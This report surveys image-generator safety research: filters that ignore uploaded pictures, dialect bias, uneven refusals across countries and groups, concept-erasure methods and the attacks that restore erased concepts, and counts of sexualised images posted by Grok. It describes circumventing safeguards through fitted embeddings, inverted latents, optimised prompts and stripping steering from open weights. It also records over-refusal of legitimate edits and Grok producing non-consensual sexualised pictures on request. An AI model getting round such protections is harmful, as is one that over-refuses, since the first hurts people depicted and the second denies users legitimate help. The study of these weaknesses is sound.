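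### When the risk is in the uploaded picture

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built EditSafetyBench to test how filters respond to uploaded photographs, which prompt benchmarks can't do. They chose 660 pictures across 11 risk categories, half safe and half unsafe, and wrote nine general instructions that make sense for any picture. Three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness. Three reduced the risk, for example by blurring sensitive details, and three asked the system to add or emphasise harmful content. They paired every picture with every instruction, for a total of 5,940 pairs.

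The safe and unsafe pictures came with identical instructions, so any difference in a system's refusals between the two groups must come from the pictures. To make the groups clearly different, the researchers used OpenAI's moderation tool to select the safe pictures with the lowest risk scores and the unsafe ones with the highest.

They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen image editor, one hosted by Alibaba and one on the researchers' own computers. This table shows the share of requests that each system blocked, calculated from the published acceptance rates:

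| Picture and instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe picture, neutral edit | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe picture, risk-reducing edit | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Safe picture, harmful edit | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, neutral edit | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Unsafe picture, risk-reducing edit | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
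| Unsafe picture, harmful edit | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% | 0% |

Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, across safe and unsafe pictures combined. The instruction affected blocking far more than the picture did. Changing the instruction from neutral to harmful raised Gemini's blocking rate by 76 percentage points when the picture was safe, while changing the picture from safe to unsafe raised it by 14 points when the instruction was neutral. When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference to either system.

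The test used only three harmful instructions, so these percentages depend heavily on how each was worded. GPT blocked one of them every time but accepted another in a third of cases, even though OpenAI's moderation tool gave both the same risk score.

The two Qwen versions share a base model, so comparing them shows what Alibaba's hosting adds. The local version blocked nothing, while the hosted version blocked 6.8% of all requests, always with an unexplained error rather than a refusal. Yang and colleagues interpret this as basic text filtering, but the table suggests that the blocking depends more on the picture. Harmful instructions hardly changed the hosted version's behaviour when the picture was safe, but unsafe pictures raised its blocking rate to about 12% whatever the instruction.

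Most of that sensitivity concerned sexual pictures. Hosted Qwen blocked 61.9% of requests with an unsafe sexual picture, and these made up nearly half of all its blocks on unsafe pictures. Gemini and GPT were also much better at recognising sexual content than other risks. Averaged over all nine instructions, GPT accepted 60.4% of requests with a safe picture from the sexual category and 14.8% with an unsafe one. In the hate category, it accepted 65.9% with a safe picture and 68.1% with an unsafe one, so it seemed not to distinguish between them. Yang and colleagues suggest the gap between categories exists because companies have much longer experience detecting nudity. Hateful meaning also depends more on context, which makes it harder to detect in a picture.

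Some of the apparent misses may have been correct decisions. The category definitions come from OpenAI's 2022 content policy, which treated pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests as political risks. GPT accepted 70.4% of requests with an "unsafe" political picture, and Gemini accepted 34.8%. OpenAI later relaxed its rules on public figures, so many of GPT's acceptances could have been correct under its newer policy.

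### Whether to refuse a neutral edit

Yang and colleagues count refusing a neutral edit to an unsafe picture as good, but they acknowledge that this is debatable. Brightening a violent photograph adds no new violence, and the user already has the picture. But a sharper version of a hateful or sexual picture may be more useful to someone who wants to spread it.

Whether a system should refuse a request depends on the category. A vendor should always refuse to improve a picture of child abuse, but a newspaper has good reason to adjust the contrast of a war photograph. Gemini's 24.2% refusal rate therefore doesn't mean that the other 75.8% of requests were all missed harms. The benchmark also recorded only whether a system accepted a request, and a system that accepts a harmful instruction can still return a harmless picture.

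Refusals of risk-reducing edits are easier to judge. Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of requests to blur, obscure or tone down an unsafe picture. Someone who wants to hide a victim's face before publishing a photograph has a legitimate need, and a refusal leaves them with only the more harmful version.

Over-blocking was rare for ordinary photographs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 200 everyday pictures unrelated to any risk category, Gemini blocked 3.6% of neutral and risk-reducing edits and GPT blocked 0.7%, the same rate OpenAI had reported for its 2025 system on real-world prompts. The paper compares these rates with 14.0% and 11.5% on the main benchmark, but those figures include edits to unsafe pictures. With safe pictures only, the main benchmark's rates are 10.9% and 7.0%. These are still much higher than the rates for everyday pictures, so a risky theme,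 such as a toy weapon, could raise the chance of a refusal even when the picture is harmless.

The study used smaller or older models than the vendors' best. OpenAI's September 2026 system has a layer meant to assess the prompt and the uploaded picture together, a capability the study found lacking.

### The same request in another dialect

Filters can also treat people differently because of how they write. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in standard American English and had GPT-5.4 translate each into five other English dialects, producing 23,080 prompts with the same content as the originals. To check the translations, they had another model turn them back into standard English, and automated scores for toxicity and meaning barely changed.

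Kim and colleagues ran the prompts through several filters. The table shows results for NSFW-T, an open-source text classifier, and the text side of OpenAI's moderation tool:

| Dialect | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmful prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
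| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged harmless prompts in Chicano English almost three times as often as the same prompts in standard American English. In one example, a description of a laptop on an unmade bed scored 0.07 for toxicity in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, above the threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's tool almost never flagged harmless prompts in any dialect, but it missed somewhat more of the harmful prompts in most dialects.

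A control experiment tested whether the filters were just reacting to unfamiliar spelling. Random typos were added to the standard prompts until CLIP's text embeddings had moved as far as they had under translation. The typos changed NSFW-T's error rate on harmless prompts by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 28 points for Chicano English, so unfamiliar spelling can't explain the larger change. The result for OpenAI's tool is less clear, because typos alone accounted for 2.8 of the 4.6 points by which detection fell in Jamaican English.

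A third filter, LatentGuard, flagged more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects. This is an improvement in itself, although Kim and colleagues call it over-flagging. The stronger evidence of unfairness is that LatentGuard also flagged harmless prompts in African American English about twice as often as in standard English (8.1% against 3.8%).

The cause appears to be training data, and a small change to that data may fix it. A classifier trained only on standard English had a false-positive rate in the dialects that differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect, the average gap fell to 0.1 points. But those dialect prompts were machine-written and of the same kind as the test prompts, and real speakers vary much more.

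No native speakers checked the translations, and the audit didn't include a commercial image generator. A chat assistant that rewrites prompts might put them into standard English before some of the filters run, which could reduce the effect. OpenAI's tool showed a similar weakness in other languages, flagging 24.1% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 31.9% in standard German.

### Countries, groups and patients

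Refusals in hosted systems also varied with place and language. For *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues sent 280 everyday prompts to three generators in English, then again in 15 languages with a country or region added. In January 2025, DALL·E 3 refused 72% of requests about politics in China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, but under 17% for English-speaking contexts. The prompts changed language and place together, so the study can't separate their effects.

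DALL·E 3 refused every attempt for only 152 of the 8,960 prompts, or 1.7%, so an overall average would have hidden the problem almost completely. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, tested in April 2026, refused no more than 20% of prompts in any subject area and showed no major differences between countries. Google's Imagen produced a picture for every prompt.

Google's newer models can be much more restrictive on some subjects. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, a study of stereotypes, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 1,831 prompts three times each to several generators. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. Its rate was 44.0% in the race category and 29.9% in the religion category. The prompts that Nano Banana 2 rejected all three times included one about a bartender after taking an order.

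Dai and colleagues attribute the missing images to filters that react when a prompt names a group and asks for a description. However, some of the prompts read more like essay topics, and Nano Banana 2 is built on a chat model that can answer in words. In a few of the cases counted as refusals, the model may have mistaken the prompt for a request for text.

A high refusal rate can be justified. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two generators to make AI-generated faces look like members of a particular race and either gay or straight. GPT Image 1 Mini refused 1,896 of 8,016 requests (24%), and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 5. GPT refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and refused more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones. It also sometimes accepted a request it had just refused. Datta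 and colleagues worry more about the acceptances, because the resulting pictures often exaggerated stereotypes. A vendor could reasonably refuse all of these requests, but refusing requests about one group more often than another is hard to defend.

Uneven filtering can also leave some groups less protected. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025) reports signs that Meta's generator refused sexualised requests about Black girls less often than those about White or Asian girls, although the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. *CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son et al., 2026) reports that AI judges without cultural context underrated harm specific to one culture by 0.82 points on a ten-point scale, and that deployed moderation tools had a similar weakness.

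*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence* covers requests for pictures of patients with 29 diseases. Adobe Firefly would not depict patients with HIV infection or liver cirrhosis because Adobe's guidelines prohibited it. The rule may protect these patients from some stigmatising pictures, but it also stops a clinic from using Firefly to illustrate a leaflet for them. Because the refusals follow Adobe's policy, they are not over-blocking in the sense of a filter error, and a more accurate filter would not fix them.

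## Concept erasure in laboratory tests

Concept erasure tries to remove a generator's ability to draw a particular concept, whereas refusing a request leaves that ability intact. It takes far less computation than retraining the model on filtered data, as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Researchers have tested it mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Erasure usually worked against a plain prompt that named the concept, but much less well when the input conveyed the concept in some other way. It is therefore unclear whether erasure removes the concept or only the link between the concept and its name.

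### Steering the noise removal

*Safe Latent Diffusion* leaves the weights alone and changes each step of the noise removal. Stable Diffusion already makes two noise predictions per step, one for the user's prompt and one for an empty prompt. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls the picture. The program exaggerates that pull, a technique called classifier-free guidance:

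ε̃ = ε(∅) + g × [ε(p) − ε(∅)]

Here ε(∅) is the prediction for the empty prompt, ε(p) is the prediction for the user's prompt, and g sets how closely the picture follows the prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion makes a third prediction, ε(S), for a text that lists unwanted content such as violence and nudity, and subtracts the pull of that text:

ε̄ = ε(∅) + g × [ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ × (ε(S) − ε(∅))]

The factor μ has a separate value for each entry of the compressed picture. Where ε(p) exceeds ε(S) by at least a set threshold, μ is 0 and the picture develops as usual. Elsewhere μ grows with the gap between the two predictions, up to a limit of 1. (The published formula has "max" where the text describes this upper limit, apparently a misprint.)

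Suppose for one entry the empty prompt gives 0.2, the user's prompt gives 0.5 and the unwanted text gives 0.6, with g = 7.5 and μ = 1. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The correction changes this to 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, so the entry moves away from the unwanted content.

The weakest setting starts correcting only after 15 steps, which preserves the composition, while the strongest starts at once. The three stronger settings also have a momentum term, which increases the correction where its direction stays the same from step to step.

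The researchers tested the method on 4,703 prompts written by real users and likely to produce inappropriate pictures, making ten pictures per prompt. Classifiers judged 39% of the unmodified model's pictures inappropriate, compared with 29% at the method's weakest setting, 13% at the second strongest and 9% at the strongest. The classifiers also wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless pictures, so the strongest setting may have left very few inappropriate ones. Only 1.5% of the prompts had toxic wording, so a blocklist would have caught few of them.

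The settings also treat borderline pictures differently. The weakest might leave the nudity in an oil painting. The medium one tended to add something like a bikini, and the stronger ones something closer to a dress, so different settings would suit an adult artist and a children's app.

A single text has to describe unsafe content ranging from theft to nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticises such composite signals as too imprecise, because weak steering leaves the unsafe content in and strong steering damages harmless parts of the picture. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a version of steering that stores several examples of a broad concept and steers away from the one most similar to the prompt, or does nothing if none is similar enough. Both kinds of steering are part of the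 program that runs the model, so the user of an open-weight model can leave them out.

### Retraining the model against a concept

To put the change into the weights, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, developed Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs only the concept's name and no pictures. A frozen copy of the original model acts as the teacher, and a second copy learns to match this target whenever its prompt names the concept c:

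target = ε*(x, t) − η × [ε*(x, c, t) − ε*(x, t)]

The asterisk marks the frozen original model's predictions, x is a half-finished picture and t is the step in the noise removal. The first term is what the original model predicts with no prompt. The bracket is how adding the concept's name changes that prediction, and η sets how far the target moves in the opposite direction. If the original model predicts 0.2 without the name and 0.5 with it, the target is −0.1 for η = 1 and −0.7 for η = 3. With η = 0, the name would have no effect.

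The target comes from a statement about probabilities. The new model should produce a picture x in proportion to

P*(x) / P*(c | x)^η

where P*(x) is how likely the original model was to produce the picture, and P*(c | x) is how strongly it associates the picture with the concept. Take two pictures that the original model was equally likely to make, one that it rates 90% likely to be a car and one that it rates 1% likely. With η = 1, the new model should make the second picture 90 times as often as the first.

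The effect also depends on which layers the researchers retrain. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, and suits removing an artist's style when the prompt names the artist. ESD-u retrains the other layers and suits removing nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

On the same 4,703 prompts, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 with its filtered training data, and 134 from version 1.4 after ESD-u. Pushing harder removed more nudity but also damaged the model's pictures of ordinary objects:

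| Strength, η | Reduction in nudity | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Going from 1 to 10 removed about half of the remaining nudity at nearly five times the damage.

Results for whole objects were uneven. Across ten object classes, erasing an object reduced how often a classifier recognised it from 78.2% of pictures to 12.6%, but also reduced recognition of the other nine objects from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing "French horn" worked almost perfectly but cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly removed the crosses, and the classifier still recognised a church in 54.2% of pictures.

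Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could circumvent the method even with access to the weights. Later tests have disproved that.

### Editing the text connection in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, avoided training altogether. In cross-attention, two matrices turn the embedding of each word into the signals that the image network uses. Their method, UCE, replaces each old matrix W₀ with a new matrix W that minimises

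Σ |W c − W₀ c\*|² + Σ |W d − W₀ d|²

The first sum covers the concepts to erase. For each one, the output for its embedding c should match the old output for a substitute c\*, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for "nudity". The second sum covers a list of concepts d whose outputs should stay as they were. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

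W = (Σ W₀ c\* cᵀ + Σ W₀ d dᵀ) × (Σ c cᵀ + Σ d dᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. An earlier method, TIME, had no list of protected concepts and only discouraged large changes to the matrix as a whole. Some later versions use both a list and this general penalty, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) explains that the penalty also guarantees that the inverse exists.

A small example shows why the list of protected words matters. Suppose embeddings have two entries and the matrix is a single row, W₀ = (10, 0), whose output measures how strongly a word steers the image toward a car-like shape. The developer wants to erase "car" and substitute "tree", whose output is 0. The last three columns show the outputs after the edit for different choices of protected words. With no words protected, the edit makes the smallest change to the matrix that brings the output for "car" to 0.

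| Word | Embedding | Before | Nothing protected | "Bus" protected | "Bus" and "tree" protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| car | (1, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| red car | (0.96, 0.28) | 9.6 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| bus | (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| tree | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 13.3 | 2.4 |

The developer erasing "car" presumably wants "red car" to disappear too and "bus" to survive. If nothing is protected, "bus" also disappears. Protecting "bus" saves it, but "red car" partly returns, and "tree", which nobody listed, now pushes the image strongly toward a car-like shape. If all of them are protected, the constraints cannot all be met, and the resulting compromise partly restores "car" itself.

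Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, which leaves room for many more erasures, but still a limited number. When the researchers erased artists from a list of 1,000 and protected the rest, pictures matched their prompts almost as well after 100 erasures as before (a CLIP score of 30.1 against 31.3). After 500 erasures, the score fell to 21.1 and picture quality collapsed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a later method, EMCID, that scales to more than 1,000 simultaneous edits.

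Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that replacing every unwanted concept with the same generic one does avoidable damage to a model's ability to generate other concepts. They proposed choosing a separate substitute for each unwanted concept.

### What happened to "red car" and "bus"

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion. Erasing "car", for example, was supposed to remove every kind of car and leave everything else alone. The researchers combined 79 everyday objects with three sizes, three colours and three materials, which gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They made four pictures per prompt and used automated models to check what each one contained.

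The last column of the table comes from a separate test with two objects in the prompt, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. It shows how often the erased object's attribute appeared on the other object.

| Method | Erased object or a variant still appeared | Other objects still appeared | Attribute appeared on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
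| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

With RECE, the most thorough method, the erased object still appeared in almost a quarter of pictures. UCE, which preserved the most, still lost about a third of everything else. Some of this is a trade-off, since UCE erased less than RECE. But RECE erased more and preserved more than the other four methods, so part of the damage comes from the method and isn't necessary for erasure.

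Erasure missed variants more often when they were further from the erased name, and it did the most damage to neighbouring concepts. For example, erasing "bird" left "red bird" intact, and erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods left the model unable to draw a blue chair. *CRCE* (2025) attributes a similar weakness to ESD's training target, which contains only the concept itself and no related ones.

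When a concept was erased, the adjective describing it stayed in the prompt, and the model applied it to another object. After the researchers erased "bench", the model's attention for "wooden" moved to the bird in the same prompt, and the model drew a wooden bird. The unmodified model also misplaced attributes about a third of the time, so erasure made an existing fault worse.

Broad categories were the hardest to erase. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time with every method. In seven of the eleven categories, the figure was above 80% for all six methods. (The paper's text gives six categories in one place and eight in another, but its published results support seven.) This is a serious problem for safety, because "violence" and "sexual content" are also broad categories with many particular forms. Erasing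 an object's 63 variants one after another worked better than erasing them all at once, but a developer would have to list them first.

The benchmark covers only objects with simple attributes, and odd combinations such as a "small red wooden car" are of little practical use and may be harder to draw than ordinary requests. Still, damage to neighbouring concepts is a form of over-blocking that a user could easily overlook, because an erased model returns a poor picture of a bus without explanation, whereas a prompt filter returns a refusal.

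### When the concept arrives without its name

Image generators can take inputs other than text prompts. A common way to personalise a model is to fit a new embedding to example pictures and use it in place of a word. Editing tools can also work backwards from a picture to an inverted latent, the noise that would produce it. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of input on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten erased concepts, such as airplanes and frogs. It compared ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains the model against hostile inputs.

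The table gives the share of pictures in which the erased concept reappeared. Without erasure, plain prompts produced it 96.1% of the time.

| How the concept reached the model | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Prompt optimised to restore it | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding fitted on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding fitted on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
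| Inverted latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training against hostile inputs worked well for text, where optimised prompts did no better than plain ones. It protected much less against an embedding fitted on the erased model, and hardly at all against inverted latents.

Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods disrupt the match between text and picture without fully erasing the concept. The results for inverted latents are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An inverted latent already contains most of the information in the original picture, so a model might reproduce an airplane from it even if the model retained little information about airplanes. Fitted embeddings have a milder form of the same problem, since they are used to add concepts that were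 absent from a model's training data. A model never trained on airplanes would be a good control. If it reproduced them as often as the erased models did, the tests would provide little evidence about what erasure had left behind.

The practical effect of concept erasure depends on where the model runs. The vendor of a hosted system decides which inputs to accept, and most users can't supply their own embeddings or latents. But they can often upload images, and an erasure method that works only on text may not affect edits to them.

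### Removed, or only disconnected

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) gives two explanations for how erasure stops a model from generating a concept. In the first, which the paper calls avoidance, the model can still generate cars, but the word "car" no longer prompts it to. In the second, removal, the word still steers the model towards cars, but the model has become very unlikely to generate one and produces something similar instead.

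The researchers tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. Besides fitting new embeddings, they gave the erased model an image that the original model had generated for 10 of 50 steps, and let it finish. They also added extra noise during generation, which lets the model produce images it would normally avoid without giving it any information about the concept. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, unrelated concepts.

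| Method | Plain prompt | Fitted embedding | Finishing a begun picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
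| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |

All seven methods look successful when tested with a plain prompt, and they differ only slightly, but the other tests show clear differences. The results for UCE and ESD-x are consistent with avoiding the concept rather than removing it. Gradient ascent, which trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, comes closest to removing it.

The extra-noise results are the most informative because the model received no picture or specially fitted input. With UCE, the model drew the erased concept 21.9% of the time, so the weights must still have held the ability to draw it. The rate is somewhat inflated because the researchers ran the test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept.

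The methods also differed in what the model drew in place of the erased concept. As erasure progressed, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to settle on one consistent replacement, as would be expected if the concept had been removed, while the two versions of ESD produced varied pictures, as if the prompt had lost its meaning.

The methods that erased concepts more thoroughly also did much more damage to unrelated ones. Across the seven methods, recovery of the erased concept with fitted embeddings and preservation of unrelated concepts had a rank correlation of 0.93, calculated from the published rates. A model that draws everything worse will also redraw the erased concept worse, so part of gradient ascent's apparent success may be general damage. Even with gradient ascent, extra noise sometimes brought back a church when fitted embeddings had failed.

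In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined models using sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They identified features that responded less strongly to a concept after erasure, then supplied the erased model with the original model's signal for a few dozen of them, without changing the prompt or the weights.

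The erased concept returned in 40 of the 67 usable combinations of erasure method and concept, counting the better of two ways of choosing where to intervene. It returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for art styles and copyrighted characters or logos. Nudity, the concept that matters most for safety, returned with all five methods that could be tested. The more successful way of choosing where to intervene had an average success rate of 40%, compared with 2% for random features and 4% for features of a different concept, so general disturbance can't explain the effect.

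These rates are probably too high. Shi and colleagues describe the main experiment as exploratory because they had adjusted the method after seeing some test results. When they fixed everything in advance and made new pictures with a model from which UCE had erased cats, a detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), down from 76% in the main experiment. With random features, it found none in 48. On a newer model, FLUX.1-schnell, the result was 11 of 48, compared with 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be chance.

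The signal also came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. Some of the recovered content may therefore have come from the signal rather than the erased model's memory. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information the erased models retained.

For UCE and ESD-x, disconnection is the better explanation. Both change only the layers that take in text, so the rest of what the model learned about cars is still in the weights, and the extra-noise test shows that the model can still generate them. For gradient ascent and STEREO, the evidence points to partial removal with heavy side effects. ESD-u falls between the two.

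### Attempts at more robust erasure

Adversarial erasure responds to these attacks by including them in the training. It alternates between searching for inputs that still bring the concept back and training the model against them. Receler, STEREO and AdvUnlearn all do this in some form. Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that the search accounts for much of the computation. Searching with 100 random samples found inputs that restored the concept more faithfully than searching with one, so training misses more of the concept after a smaller search. Their method, S-GRACE, keeps the single sample but adds a term that holds the search close to the concept's meaning in CLIP. On their measure, this closed about two fifths of the gap between the one-sample and 100-sample searches. S-GRACE takes four minutes per concept.

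Weng and colleagues instead added a module, IRECE, that locates the part of a half-finished picture corresponding to the erased concept and replaces it with fresh noise. In the hardest test, with inverted latents from the erased model, IRECE cut the share of pictures showing the concept from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. However, the user of an open-weight model can remove the module.

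Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, designed a method for newer and larger models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev. These have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image network. The method, BLOCK, replaces it with a transcoder, a small network trained to give the same output y from the same input x by way of a list of features z:

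z = TopK(Ax + a), y = Bz + b

A and B are matrices, a and b are fixed offsets, and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Because few features are active at once, the researchers can find those that respond to "Van Gogh" and redirect them with little effect on the rest. On FLUX.1-dev, BLOCK's accuracy in removing styles was up to 21 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods. It also performed better when removing several concepts in sequence.

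Kumar and colleagues describe the change as non-removable even when users have the weights, because the model can't work without the layer. This claim resembles the one made for ESD in 2023 and deserves similar caution. BLOCK acts on the signals coming from the text and leaves the image network unchanged, so by design it disconnects the concept without removing it. It also offers little protection for a model whose original version is already public, but could help more if a developer applied it before the first release.

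### Erasure in released products

At least two released products have used some form of concept erasure. DALL·E 3 steers images away from racy content with a method similar to Safe Latent Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs gave its FLUX models extra training with the same aim as ESD. The Safe Latent Diffusion researchers also released their method through Hugging Face's Diffusers library as an option for developers.

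Most of the error rates in this section come from tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with erased concepts such as cars, churches and Van Gogh, and used academic methods that the companies may not have used. The rates don't measure how well either company's version works. DALL·E 3's other filters could still catch a concept that survived the steering. A downloaded copy of FLUX may have no other filters running, so the tests with fitted embeddings and internal signals are more relevant to it. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which retraining on a few samples restored erased concepts, a risk that Black Forest Labs could not measure directly.

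## Counts of sexualised images made with Grok, and the restrictions that followed

Most hosted systems deliver each picture privately, so outsiders can't count what users obtain. But Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), has a public account on X, the social network that xAI also owns. In the winter of 2025–26, that account posted edited photographs, and several groups collected them and estimated how many were sexualised.

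### How the editing feature worked

A user could reply to someone else's photograph, tag Grok's account and ask for a change. The account then posted the altered picture in the same thread, whether or not the person in it had agreed. Users had been asking for edits that undressed women since at least May 2025, and these requests became more common in December. On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In the nine days to 8 January, the account posted more than 4.4 million pictures, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

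xAI already allowed a lot of sexual content. In August 2025 it had introduced a "Spicy Mode" on Grok's website that could produce full nudity. Lawyers for Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing the company, found that Grok's instructions prohibited helping with crime but set no limits on fictional adult sexual content, including violent themes, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). X, however, said in January that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity.

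Users could get these pictures with simple, direct requests, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European research group. The Grok account also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda when openly asked, which suggests that the prompt filter was weak or absent for other kinds of content too.

### What each group counted

AI Forensics published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of the account's pictures and had one of Google's Gemini models label them. Bouchaud then checked 100 of them by hand and got the same proportions, although so small a check could easily miss an error of several percentage points.

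Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 pictures posted from 1 to 7 January. One model detected women and the other classified pictures as sexual or not. The reporters reviewed a selection by hand and called their estimate conservative.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million pictures made with Grok. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about 3 million of the full set. The sample included 101 sexualised pictures of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

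The results are easier to compare as shares of everything the account posted. The last column is calculated from the published figures. The CCDH entry in that column is based on the estimate of almost two million pictures of women reported in The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

| Count | Period | What it included | Share of pictures | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
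| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% | 43% |
| New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Women in sexualised pictures | 41% | 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | About 41–43% |

The newspaper's total of 1.8 million and the CCDH's 3 million therefore differ mainly because the CCDH also counted men. The three results for women are close, though some of that agreement may be coincidence, since the groups used different definitions and dates.

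Another widely quoted figure, 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified pictures an hour, comes from an analysis that Bloomberg reported on 7 January. It covered 24 hours from 5 to 6 January and put Grok's output at 84 times that of the five largest deepfake websites combined. The counts over longer periods imply higher averages, about 8,300 an hour for the newspaper's estimate and 11,400 for the CCDH's.

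The detection company Copyleaks gave a far lower figure for 31 December, about one image a minute. It counted only non-consensual sexualised images in the stream it was watching and called the figure conservative, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

### How uncertain the figure for children is

The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised pictures of children rests on 101 pictures, so chance matters. When a random sample contains k examples of something rare, the count typically varies by about √k from one sample to the next. A 95% range is therefore roughly

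101 ± 1.96 × √101 = 101 ± 20

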